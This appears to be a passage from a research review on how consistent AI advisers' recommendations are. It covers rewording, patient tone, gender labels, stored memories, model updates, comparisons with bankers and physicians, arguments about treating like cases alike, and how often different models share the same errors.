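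Asking the client worked much better. The researchers took 200 of the households and, in each case, showed the models an earlier answer and a current one that differed by one level. In one version of the exchange, the adviser asked whether the difference was deliberate, and the client replied that today's answer was a mistake. In another, the client replied that she had changed her mind. Ideally the advice would stay put after the first reply and move after the second. These are the averages for the seven models, in percentage points:

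| What the model received | Movement when the new answer was a mistake | Movement when the change was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| The answers alone | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The answers and the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| The answers, the question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning weakened the response to mistakes and to real changes equally, because it gave the model no way to tell them apart. The client's reply provided the information needed to do so. It worked nearly as well when the researchers put the question and reply into a single prompt, so the advice became steadier because of the information rather than the conversation. A client who has changed her answer could probably get much of the benefit by explaining why in her first message.

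The result is a best case, however. The replies were scripted and perfectly clear, whereas a real client may not know why she answered differently. The researchers also supplied the question, so the test doesn't show that a model would ask it unprompted.

### The same question in other words

A client's attitude to risk should affect her portfolio, even if one answer measures it badly. Other differences between two prompts should not change the advice. A difference is irrelevant if a competent adviser who knew the facts would give the same advice in both cases. The clearest example is a change of wording that keeps the same meaning.

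The wording of a question matters in law because some American judges have begun to consult chatbots about what ordinary words mean. Judge Kevin Newsom did so in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 similar insurance scenarios. They asked about each scenario in nine forms, including a question ending in "yes or no", the same question ending in "no or yes", and a request to agree or disagree that the person was covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict under all nine forms.

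A model fails this test if even one of its nine verdicts differs from the rest, so how often two verdicts disagree is more informative. Based on the published counts, two different forms of the same question would have led GPT-4, the best-known model in the study, to opposite verdicts about 31% of the time. Most of the verdicts that went against a model's own majority came from negatively worded questions, such as whether the model disagreed that John was covered. But when the researchers left out the four most disruptive forms, verdicts were still unanimous in only a third of cases. Most of the other models were small, several had no training in following instructions, and all 15 are now old.

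More recent evidence on rewording is mixed. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as graders of other models' work and found that rewording the prompt reduced agreement more than repeating it did for nearly all of them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 reworded decision problems. The second study used only rewordings that had passed a check for preserving the original meaning and constraints, which may explain part of the difference. It also compared overall rates, which can hide changes in individual answers.

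### How a person sounds and who they are

A patient's tone is harder to rule out as irrelevant, because an anxious description might be a sign of something. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, used doctors as a check on this. They rewrote medical cases to make the patient sound more emotional or less certain, or to change or omit the patient's gender. Before changing gender, they excluded cases that contained gender-specific medical information. Ten physicians and five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

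GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view in 91.7% of the original decisions, slightly more often than individual physicians did. When the patient's language became more colourful, its score fell by 10 points. Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical details, so the researchers looked separately at the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. On those, the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 points (MedGemma) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B), with GPT-4o losing 3.6. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this small change is partly due to the researchers having selected cases on which physicians' decisions were steady. The models' losses are the more useful result, though they come from older models and the study included none of the current leading ones.

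Stating a person's gender can also change the advice when the rest of the prompt stays the same. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for financial advice. They took the requests that did not reveal the writer's gender, added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random, and sent them to GPT-5.2. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the recommended share of diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points. With the label held constant, requests written by women led to a share 0.96 points lower than requests written by men, a bigger difference than the label made. The women's requests mentioned debt and safe savings more often, and the men's mentioned stocks more often, so some of that difference may be a proper response to what each person wanted.

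The label's half-point effect is much smaller than the variation between sessions. When GPT-5.2 received the same request five times, the stock share it recommended typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so a woman who asked twice would not notice the effect. But it pushes women's advice in one direction, so it is a bias that averaging many sessions would not remove.

Labels for race had almost no effect on GPT-5.2's advice, but that may not hold for other labels or countries. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) kept the request the same and varied details such as gender, caste and district. The advice given to profiles labelled with historically disadvantaged castes or tribes led to substantially lower projected resources.

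### What the chatbot remembers

Major chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can store facts about a user and add them to later conversations, usually as text that the user doesn't see. Two people who type the same question may therefore send different prompts. Whether a stored fact is relevant depends on the question. For example, a user's vegetarianism should affect recipe suggestions but not pension advice.

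*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 invented combinations of memories and questions. In 200 cases, the memories came from a part of the user's life unrelated to the question, and they distorted the typical model's reply 53% of the time. In another 200, the memories recorded the user's beliefs or identity, and the question called for an objective answer. The typical model leaned towards the user's views in at least 97% of these cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, 4% and 59% respectively.

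The researchers used a search program to find combinations that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies went wrong, so these percentages don't estimate how often memory spoils ordinary advice. If the three replies were independent, the typical model's 53% would mean that between 22% and 53% of single replies to these hard cases went wrong. The memories were still the main cause, since failures involving unrelated memories became 2 to 12 times rarer when the researchers swapped the memories at random between cases.

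The remaining 100 cases tested whether models used memories when they should. They showed a drawback of the simplest fix, which is to give the model only the memories that closely resemble the question. A strict filter reduced failures with unrelated memories from 50% to zero and failures with beliefs from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed to use a helpful memory properly in 97% of cases, up from 20%. Such a filter could easily drop a patient's allergy when she asks about a sore throat, because the two may share few words.

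Even a relevant history doesn't always help. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave eight fairly small models the records of 2,000 patients at successive points. The models' predictions were 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points less accurate when they followed a patient through the whole sequence than when they judged each point separately.

### A new version of the model

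Providers replace their models every few months, and a new version can be much harsher or more lenient than the old one. The clearest measurement comes from scientific peer review. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference, using the conference's own form. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) than with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Between two versions of Gemini, the share fell by 53 points on 60 papers. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. When Guo ran the same version twice on about two dozen papers, between one and five received a different verdict.

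Most of the change was level noise. On another 57 papers, the two versions of Opus gave fairly similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.73, but the newer one accepted far fewer papers. Even when both were told that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of one sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. One reason is that the newer version found more to criticise. In critiques that Guo had rewritten in a neutral style, it listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version.

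Reviewing a paper differs from advising a client, and newer model versions aren't always harsher. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of several models as essay markers and found that their severity changed by different amounts and in different directions, even within one family of models. The medical evidence is thinner. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put 12 scenarios to three chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to the guidelines and others further away, and some changes may have been ordinary variation between sessions.

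A new version can also improve the advice, for example by reflecting a guideline that has changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed models, therefore measures the share of requests on which two versions choose different outcomes, but treats those requests as cases to inspect rather than as errors. For a person whose facts and guidelines have not changed, though, a new version is like a different doctor practicing under the old doctor's name.

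### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train a model to give equivalent prompts equivalent answers. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) did this in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, using real questions about jobs and investments, each in a male and a female version. The model writes several replies to each pair, a program scores them, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. Replies score well if they are rich in information and about equally rich for the male and female versions.

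After training, the gap between the average information scores for men and women shrank. On job questions, the scores went from 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women to 4.56 for both. On investment questions, they went from 4.35 for men and 4.56 for women to 4.45 and 4.48. This is weak evidence that the method works, because neither gap was statistically significant before training and the model was very small, with about a billion parameters.

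A more basic flaw is that the score measures *entropy*, which depends only on how often each symbol appears in the reply. "Put 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds" and "Put 40% in stocks and 60% in bonds" contain the same symbols, so they have the same entropy and would count as perfectly consistent. The study therefore shows that training can equalise this statistic between replies to men and women, but not that they received the same advice.

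*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses a more direct reward for systems that look up documents before they answer. Rewording a question often made these systems fetch different documents, which is one reason their answers changed. The method trains the model on six rewordings of each question and rewards answers that resemble one another. The researchers also checked accuracy on the original questions, because a model could earn the reward by giving the same vague reply to everything.

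Both methods depend on someone deciding in advance which prompts are equivalent. Male and female versions of a question about index funds may well be equivalent, but prompts in which the client answers the risk question differently are not. A model that learned to treat those prompts as equivalent would give consistent advice by ignoring what the client said.

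## Are AI advisors more consistent than professionals on the same cases?

Disagreement rates for AI models can't be compared with the earlier rates for underwriters or pathologists, because the cases were different. Some researchers have given the same cases to people and to language models, mostly in finance. The models often look more consistent, but researchers usually compare one model asked many times with many people asked once, which favours the model.

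### Forty-nine bankers and two chatbots

In *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?*, Hens and Nordlie (2024) compared how bankers and chatbots scored ten investors from short descriptions. In autumn 2023, up to 49 bankers at one Swiss bank scored how much risk each investor could take, on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard (now Gemini) scored the same investors 16 times each over about seven weeks.

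For two of the investors, the bankers' answers covered the whole 1-to-5 scale. Bard's scores for the same investor often spanned two or three points, and ChatGPT's varied by at most two. The University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025), a summary of the published version, lists the bankers' greater variability as a key finding.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different numbers of answers. A score with a 3% chance of appearing in any one answer has a 78% chance of appearing at least once in 49 answers, but a 39% chance in 16. Hens and Nordlie acknowledge that the larger number of bankers may explain some of their wider range.

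A bigger problem is that the 49 bankers are different people, whereas ChatGPT's 16 scores all come from one advisor. The bankers' scores therefore contain level, pattern and occasion noise, and ChatGPT's contain only occasion noise. Suppose, for illustration, that people and AI models are equally noisy when they recommend a share of stocks for a client. Differences in general caution have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, differences of opinion about this kind of client 8 points, and changes from one occasion to the next 5 points. If the three are independent, their squares add up:

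| What the researchers collect | Noise it contains | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from each of many people | Level, pattern and occasion (36 + 64 + 25) | 11.2 points |
| One answer from each of many models | Level, pattern and occasion (36 + 64 + 25) | 11.2 points |
| Many answers from one person | Occasion (25) | 5 points |
| Many answers from one model | Occasion (25) | 5 points |

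A study that compared the first row with the last would find people more than twice as noisy as AI, even though the example assumes the two are equally noisy.

Hens and Nordlie assumed that a client gets a banker at random and consults a chatbot at a random moment, so the advice depends on some luck in both cases. The comparison is reasonable for someone choosing between that bank and ChatGPT. But the bank could remove much of the luck by sending every client to the same banker, so the result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot is more consistent than a person. A client who hasn't chosen a chatbot also faces differences between models. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed one portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries and found that the advice depended on the model and hardly at all on the country.

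The chatbots' average scores were mostly within a point of the bankers'. To estimate what the differences would cost, Hens and Nordlie treated the bankers' average as correct and calculated the loss to a client whose portfolio followed a chatbot's score instead. The median loss was equivalent to 0.11% or 0.12% of return, depending on the chatbot, while private banking advice in Switzerland typically costs about 1%. The largest loss, from Bard, was 3.12%.

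The same formula applies to the bankers. They disagreed most about two investors, one of whom received an average score of 3.2 from the bankers and 4.4 from both chatbots. A portfolio based on the chatbots' average would cost this investor about 0.4%, while one based on a score of 1, which at least one banker gave, would cost about 1.4%. An unlucky choice of banker could therefore do more damage. However, a second banker would probably have given a different score, whereas if the bankers' average was right, the two chatbots erred in the same direction, so consulting both would not have revealed the problem.

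### Private bankers and nine models

A second study used many more models. In late 2019 and early 2020, 190 advisers in Western European private banking each considered ten fictional wealthy clients and recommended one of seven portfolios for each, numbered from least to most risky. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in the working paper *Financial advice behavior*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite to advise the same clients. The 2026 version in the *Journal of Corporate Finance* covers nine models, according to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026).

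The advisers projected their own preferences onto clients, as in the Canadian records and the German experiment. With the fictional clients, this appeared mainly in the riskiest recommendations. Advisers who took more risk with their own money were more likely to choose the portfolios with the most equities. The working paper also tested whether a model would project an adviser's preferences. One version of the prompt gave the model a real adviser's age, experience and personal investments, and told it to disregard any bias from that background. Gemini still projected the adviser's risk-taking onto the clients when given this profile, but not without it. GPT-4o showed essentially no projection in either version.

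Most of the nine models erred differently, by placing clients in cautious portfolios and responding less than the advisers did to differences between clients. This can make a model look consistent, since one that recommends Portfolio 2 to everyone will always give the same client the same recommendation. The intraclass correlation accounts for this by comparing the noise with the variation between clients. Suppose the advisers' recommendations have a variance of 1.5 between clients and 1.0 from noise, while a model's have a variance of 0.2 from each source. The model has a fifth of the noise, but its intraclass correlation is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the advisers.

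The models also differed from one another. In the working paper, the advisers' average recommendation was 3.68 on the seven-portfolio scale. Without an adviser's profile in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 0.19 lower and Gemini 1.15 lower, so the two models were almost one portfolio apart. Among the nine models in the published study, some newer ones recommended more risk than the advisers. One configuration of GPT-5.2 recommended each portfolio about as often as the advisers did, but it may have recommended them to different clients.

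King's College London estimates that £100,000 would grow over 20 years to £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious AI configuration. A typical 1% annual fee would cut the human figure to about £190,300, nearly eliminating the advantage. These sums measure the effect of caution common to a model's recommendations, which is bias if the human advisers were right, but not how much those recommendations vary.

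The working paper's design also shows how easily a study can end up comparing a crowd with a single model. The researchers queried each model once for every combination of adviser and client. When the prompt left out the adviser's profile, they sent the same text about 190 times and compared the replies with those of 190 different people. They set the temperature to 0.5 to balance consistency with human-like variability, so they partly chose how much the models' replies varied.

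### When the client's answer changes

The German experiment by Rumpf and colleagues compared only people. Their 2026 paper, *From Humans to Algorithms*, adds a language model. Bakshi and colleagues report that the model responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as professional and lay advisers did.

This seems to conflict with the finding that most models responded too little to differences between clients. The likely explanation is that models rely heavily on a client's risk tolerance when it is stated and make less use of everything else. The German profiles stated it, while Baeckström and Matkovskyy asked their participants to judge each client's willingness to take risks from a description of the client's finances, experience and way of life.

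People don't answer the risk question reliably, so advice that depends heavily on their answer is less stable. In the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, a changed answer moved the recommended stock share by 24 to 35 points, so an adviser who responded a third as strongly would move it by 8 to 12. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different questions and the threefold difference comes from a single model. Bakshi and colleagues also found that households whose answers differed by one level held stock shares about 10 points apart, other things being equal, while the models' recommendations differed by 20 to 29 points. But people often leave their investments alone whatever their attitude to risk, so their portfolios are a poor substitute for a human adviser's recommendations.

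An AI advisor could therefore be more consistent than a human one when the client's file is identical, but less consistent when the client changes one answer. Bakshi and colleagues do not claim that the models give worse advice than people, since any advisor who tied the portfolio so closely to one answer would produce the same swings.

### Disability assessments, student notes and appeals

Outside finance, "consistency" can also mean that an advisor's ratings of a case fit their decision about it, rather than that repeated or independent judgments of the case agree. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. The experts and models rated how well each person functioned and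 decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care, which Polish disability boards consider when deciding on benefits. In both groups, the ratings were not significantly related to the decisions.

Inconsistency in this study means that two answers from one judge don't fit together, so a judge could be inconsistent and still give the same two answers every time. The samples were also small, so the study could have missed a real relationship.

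Physicians and psychologists rated functioning similarly, but physicians decided that care was necessary in an average of 3.7 cases out of ten and psychologists in 5.4. In interviews, most physicians defined "basic life needs" as things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. Most of the models used something close to the physicians' definition. They might therefore agree in refusing support to someone whose main difficulty is communication, but their agreement would not show which definition is right.

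Wodziński and colleagues ran each model three times and counted each run as a separate judge, for a total of 21. Three runs of one model are closer to one physician asked three times than to three physicians. The models averaged 3.6 decisions in favour of care, almost the same as the physicians, but each model judged 20 cases and each physician only ten, so the averages are comparable only if the researchers adjusted for this.

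Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, measured repeatability directly. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, they had four models score 122 summaries that medical students had written about simulated patients. Each model scored every summary five times under each of four prompts, at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly ever changed a score, with a kappa of at least 0.99. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, had kappas between 0.32 and 0.52 but intraclass correlations of at least 0.88. This gap is probably in part because kappa treats a change from 1 to 2 as complete disagreement, while the intraclass correlation penalises small changes less.

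Mistral Large came closest to the experts but was not the most repeatable model. With the best prompt, it matched the experts' scores 77% of the time, compared with 71% for Claude, 67% for GPT-4o and 60% for Mistral 7B.

These results don't show whether the models were more consistent than the experts. Two experts had scored the summaries separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed, and Stadler and colleagues used only the agreed scores. Using only those scores hides the variation among people, whereas the study of Swiss bankers exaggerated it. The task was also easier to do consistently than giving most advice, because the experts and models followed a detailed scoring guide.

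Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave three models 500 appeals on which the judges had split, which allows a rough comparison in law. Federal appeals normally go to three judges, and when one dissents, two of the three possible pairs disagree, or 67%. Two runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed at most 6% of the time. But the researchers had picked these appeals because a judge dissented, which guaranteed a high rate of disagreement among the judges. The judges also worked from the full case, while the models worked from a five-paragraph summary.

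### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, researchers would ask the same professionals about the same cases twice, far enough apart for them to forget their first answers. They would also run several models on those cases, several times each, and give both groups the same information. They could then compare one professional's two answers with two answers from one model, and the differences between professionals with the differences between models. They would need to choose the cases without regard to whether professionals had already disagreed about them, and use a measure such as pairwise disagreement, which doesn't grow just because one group gave more answers.

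| Study | Same people retested? | Several models? | Same information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens and Nordlie | No | Two | Yes |
| Baeckström and Matkovskyy | No | Nine in the published version | Yes, except where the prompt added an adviser's profile |
| Wodziński and colleagues | No | Seven | Same kind of cases, but twice as many for each model |
| Stadler and colleagues | No | Four | Mostly, though the models' scoring guide had extra explanations |

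None of the four studies retested its human judges, so none can show that a model is more consistent than a single professional. The Swiss study supports the narrower claim that one chatbot's repeated answers can vary less than answers from different bankers.

Breast biopsy research already has the human data for a better comparison. In B-Path, pathologists diagnosing atypia agreed with each other 43% of the time and with their own earlier readings 53% of the time. Researchers could run several AI models repeatedly on the same slides and compare both figures directly. A model that repeated its diagnosis of atypia 70% of the time would be more consistent than the typical pathologist in the study, but it would still contradict itself on 30% of those readings.

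## When is inconsistent advice a fault, and when is it useful?

Lawyers and philosophers debated the value of consistency, mostly in judges, long before anyone measured it. Their arguments only partly apply to advisors.

### Like cases

The oldest argument for consistency is the maxim "treat like cases alike", which goes back to Aristotle. In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered the maxim central to justice but called it an "empty form" until someone settles which likenesses matter. A murder law can justly ignore a killer's hair colour, but not whether the killer was sane. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, goes further and calls the maxim a "largely useless tautology" without a criterion for which likenesses matter.

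This objection matters when two clients differ and someone has to decide whether the difference is relevant. It matters little when the same model gets the same client's file twice, because only the session has changed, and nobody thinks that justifies different advice.

Marmor (2004) argues in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* that the maxim "treat like cases alike" adds something only when good reasons don't settle a case. When they do, a judge who follows them will decide similar cases the same way without needing the maxim. Suppose any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be proportionate for an armed robbery, and one judge has given a robber 10 years. A second robber, whose crime was identical, gets 12. Since 12 years is also proportionate, he can complain only that the first robber got less.

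Marmor grants that the second robber may suspect prejudice, and that uniform sentences would reassure him. But he thinks published reasons and appeals do this better, since a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. Foran (2022), in *The cornerstone of our law*, gives consistency a larger role when courts review government decisions. He treats it as a background principle that helps courts assess whether a decision was reasonable, but not as a separate ground for overturning one.

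Marmor's alternatives are less available to someone who consults a chatbot. She sees only her own conversation, so she can't compare the advice she gets with anyone else's, and she has no court of appeal.

### Luck, error and reliance

Inconsistent advice also makes outcomes depend on luck. Two patients with the same ulcer and the same risk of stroke may hear opposite recommendations about a blood thinner because of a random draw. Their equal chances of getting the better advice don't justify the difference, because both could have received it. John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something indivisible, fairness requires giving them equal chances of it, a view discussed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). But a lottery is fair because there isn't enough for everyone, and sound advice isn't scarce in that way.

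When conflicting answers mean that at least one advisor is wrong, removing the conflict doesn't necessarily remove the mistake. Averaging several estimates of a recovery time cancels some of the noise, but picking one at random and always repeating it leaves the expected error unchanged.

Clients also need to rely on advice over time. Marmor argues that people must be able to predict their taxes to plan, whereas a criminal has no particular claim to know the exact length of a punishment beforehand. Advice is more like tax because clients plan around it. An investor who moves into stocks in January on a chatbot's recommendation and out again in June on a second recommendation may do worse than if she had followed either plan throughout. This argument applies even when both plans were defensible, which makes it the best reason for consistency on open questions. Advisors can still change their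 advice when the facts or the evidence have changed, provided they explain the change.

### Questions with more than one good answer

Some questions have several defensible answers, and negligence law accepts any of them. Marmor gives two reasons for letting judges rule differently in like cases. First, the effects of a ruling are hard to foresee, so trying different rulings may show which works better. Second, people differ in how they weigh values that have no common scale, and different rulings can suit different populations.

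Both reasons apply to a painful knee, but neither supports random variation in advice. Varied advice serves patients' different preferences only if it is matched to them. If a coin toss decides what to recommend to a patient who dreads surgery and to one who dreads another year of pain, each has an even chance of getting the option that suits them less. Marmor notes that experiments are pointless unless someone monitors the results. Hedden and Raghavan prove that if everyone pools what they know and always picks the option that looks best so far, they are more likely in the long run to miss the better of two options than if several groups learn separately. This supports some variety, but a clinical trial would find the better treatment more reliably, and with the patients' consent.

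Another objection is that rules that force agreement can ignore relevant differences. Hart completed the maxim with "treat different cases differently". A lifecycle fund based only on age gives two 40-year-olds the same portfolio, even if one has a secure job and the other doesn't. Strictly, this objection is about which facts the rule counts, because an advisor could consider every relevant fact and still give the same file the same answer. But ignoring facts makes consistency easier, as the models' cautious portfolios showed, so agreement on identical files is worth little by itself.

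Disagreement can also be informative. None of the models that Landon and colleagues tested produced a warning that the hospital decisions were uncertain, but a doctor who asked twice and got opposite answers might have realised that they were. This is a poor way to find out, because most people ask once, and a conflict between two answers can't show whether the question is open or one answer is careless. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of clinical second opinions, lists what a good second opinion can do besides disagree, such as identifying missing information and risks that the first doctor underestimated.

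### What a second advisor can catch

The strongest argument for variety is that different advisors can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a yes-or-no question, and an advisor answers 100 of the questions wrong. A second advisor who errs at the same rate, but independently of the first, will get about 10 of those 100 wrong and the other 90 right. If everyone consults one model that always errs on the same 100 questions, asking it again corrects none of them.

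The 90 corrections are only potential, because a client with two conflicting answers doesn't know which is right. The second advisor also errs in 90 of the 900 cases that the first got right. The two therefore disagree in 180 cases, and each is right in half of them. A third independent advisor could break the ties, and a majority vote of the three would be wrong in only 28 cases.

Real advisors are neither fully independent nor identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often two judges are wrong together:

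both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. When both advisors are wrong 10% of the time, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Correlation between errors | Cases in 1,000 where both are wrong | Share of the first advisor's errors that the second gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 32.5 | 67.5% |
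| 0.4 | 46 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18% |
| 1 (same mistakes) | 100 | 0% |

A second session with the same model can help if some of the model's errors are occasion noise. Suppose a model is always wrong on 60 of the 1,000 cases and answers at random on another 80. Each session then contains about 100 errors, and a second session gets about 20 of those right. If the developer made the model store its first answer to each question and repeat it, there would still be about 100 errors, but asking again would no longer reveal any of them.

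### One model for everyone

Computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by all decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming of a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed two firms that each hire one candidate. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate shared one. However accurate the private algorithms are, there is some higher accuracy for the shared one at which both firms prefer to use it, even though they would hire better people overall if each used its own.

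Something similar could happen with medical advice. Suppose two clinics have independent advisors who are each wrong on 12% of cases, and both clinics switch to a shared model that is always wrong on the same 10%. Errors at a first visit fall from 120 per 1,000 patients to 100. But the number of patients who would get a wrong answer at both clinics rises from about 14 to 100, so a second opinion from the other clinic no longer catches any errors.

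Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision doesn't necessarily wrong the person it misjudges. They say the moral problem arises when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, and the same person is arbitrarily turned away everywhere. For example, if one clinic's software misreads a patient's unusual description of chest pain, she can try another clinic, but that won't help if every clinic uses the same software.

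Hedden and Raghavan (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 hiring study) reply that monoculture doesn't exclude more people overall. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. This is a good reply about jobs but not about advice, where no fixed number of people must be badly advised. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work, but they concede that monoculture would probably exclude more people in film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. Medical and financial advice is closer to film awards than to hiring in this respect.

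They also point out that one system can pool many algorithms. In their hiring simulations, a shared ranking that averaged the firms' separate estimates did slightly better than letting each firm use its own. A chatbot could likewise consult several models before answering, and so be consistent without losing the benefits of variety. But the simulations assumed that the estimates had independent errors, so the benefit for AI advice depends on how often language models make the same mistakes.

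### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Language models make the same errors much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random picks among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

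In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine votes with that correlation carry as much information as about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The same calculation for human annotators gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. However, the study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and many of those people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been defensible readings.

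Models' errors on legal questions cluster in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, partly because the vote included models that scored below 60%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that figure means very little, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would include a correct guess 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues nonetheless take it as a sign that the group "knows" the answer.

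When every model makes the same mistake, no vote among them can correct it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven current systems 32 real patient cases, and all seven failed 11 of them. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. Doctors had picked cases they expected to mislead AI, so these numbers don't show how often models share errors on ordinary patients. Pairs of systems passed or failed together 74% of the time, only moderately above the 67% expected if they failed independently.

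Choosing a model from another company may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity as well as from their text. With one method of reading internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the shared error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the shared error rate rose slightly. Accuracy often matters more. By the formula, a second advisor with a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.4 shares about 31 mistakes per 1,000 cases with the first advisor in the table, roughly as many as one with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.25.

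A person may be a better check on a model than another model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research had typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models on 2,133 written cases. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, compared with about 51% across all cases. Groups that combined physicians and models were the most accurate.

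The five models in that study are now old, and newer ones miss fewer diagnoses, so it is unknown what share of the missed diagnoses a physician would catch today. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that models trained on doctors' writing may also learn the errors doctors tend to make, and recommends testing models and doctors on the same cases. Physicians' mistakes may also become more alike if they come to rely on the same few models.

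### Consistency about the uncertainty

An advisor can tell people much of what they would learn from conflicting advice, without contradicting itself. Asked twice about the patient whose ulcer has barely healed, a model might answer "restart the blood thinner" in one session and "wait" in the other. Or it might explain both times that either choice is reasonable, that restarting lowers the risk of a stroke but raises the risk of another bleed, and that the guidelines don't settle the matter. It might then lean slightly towards restarting in one session and slightly towards waiting in the other. The second pair of answers are consistent about the options, the reasons and the uncertainty, even though they favor different options.

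This fits Marmor's account of coherence, which requires an advisor to apply reasons consistently but allows different decisions where the reasons leave the choice open. It also reduces the role of luck. A patient who fears a stroke more than a bleed can reach the same choice from either explanation, so her choice depends on her priorities rather than on which explanation she happened to get.

The strength of the recommendation has to be stable too. If a model calls the decision nearly even in one session and urges the patient to restart in the next, it has contradicted itself about how much is known. A description can also be stable but wrong, for example if the model leaves out the same reasonable treatment in every session.

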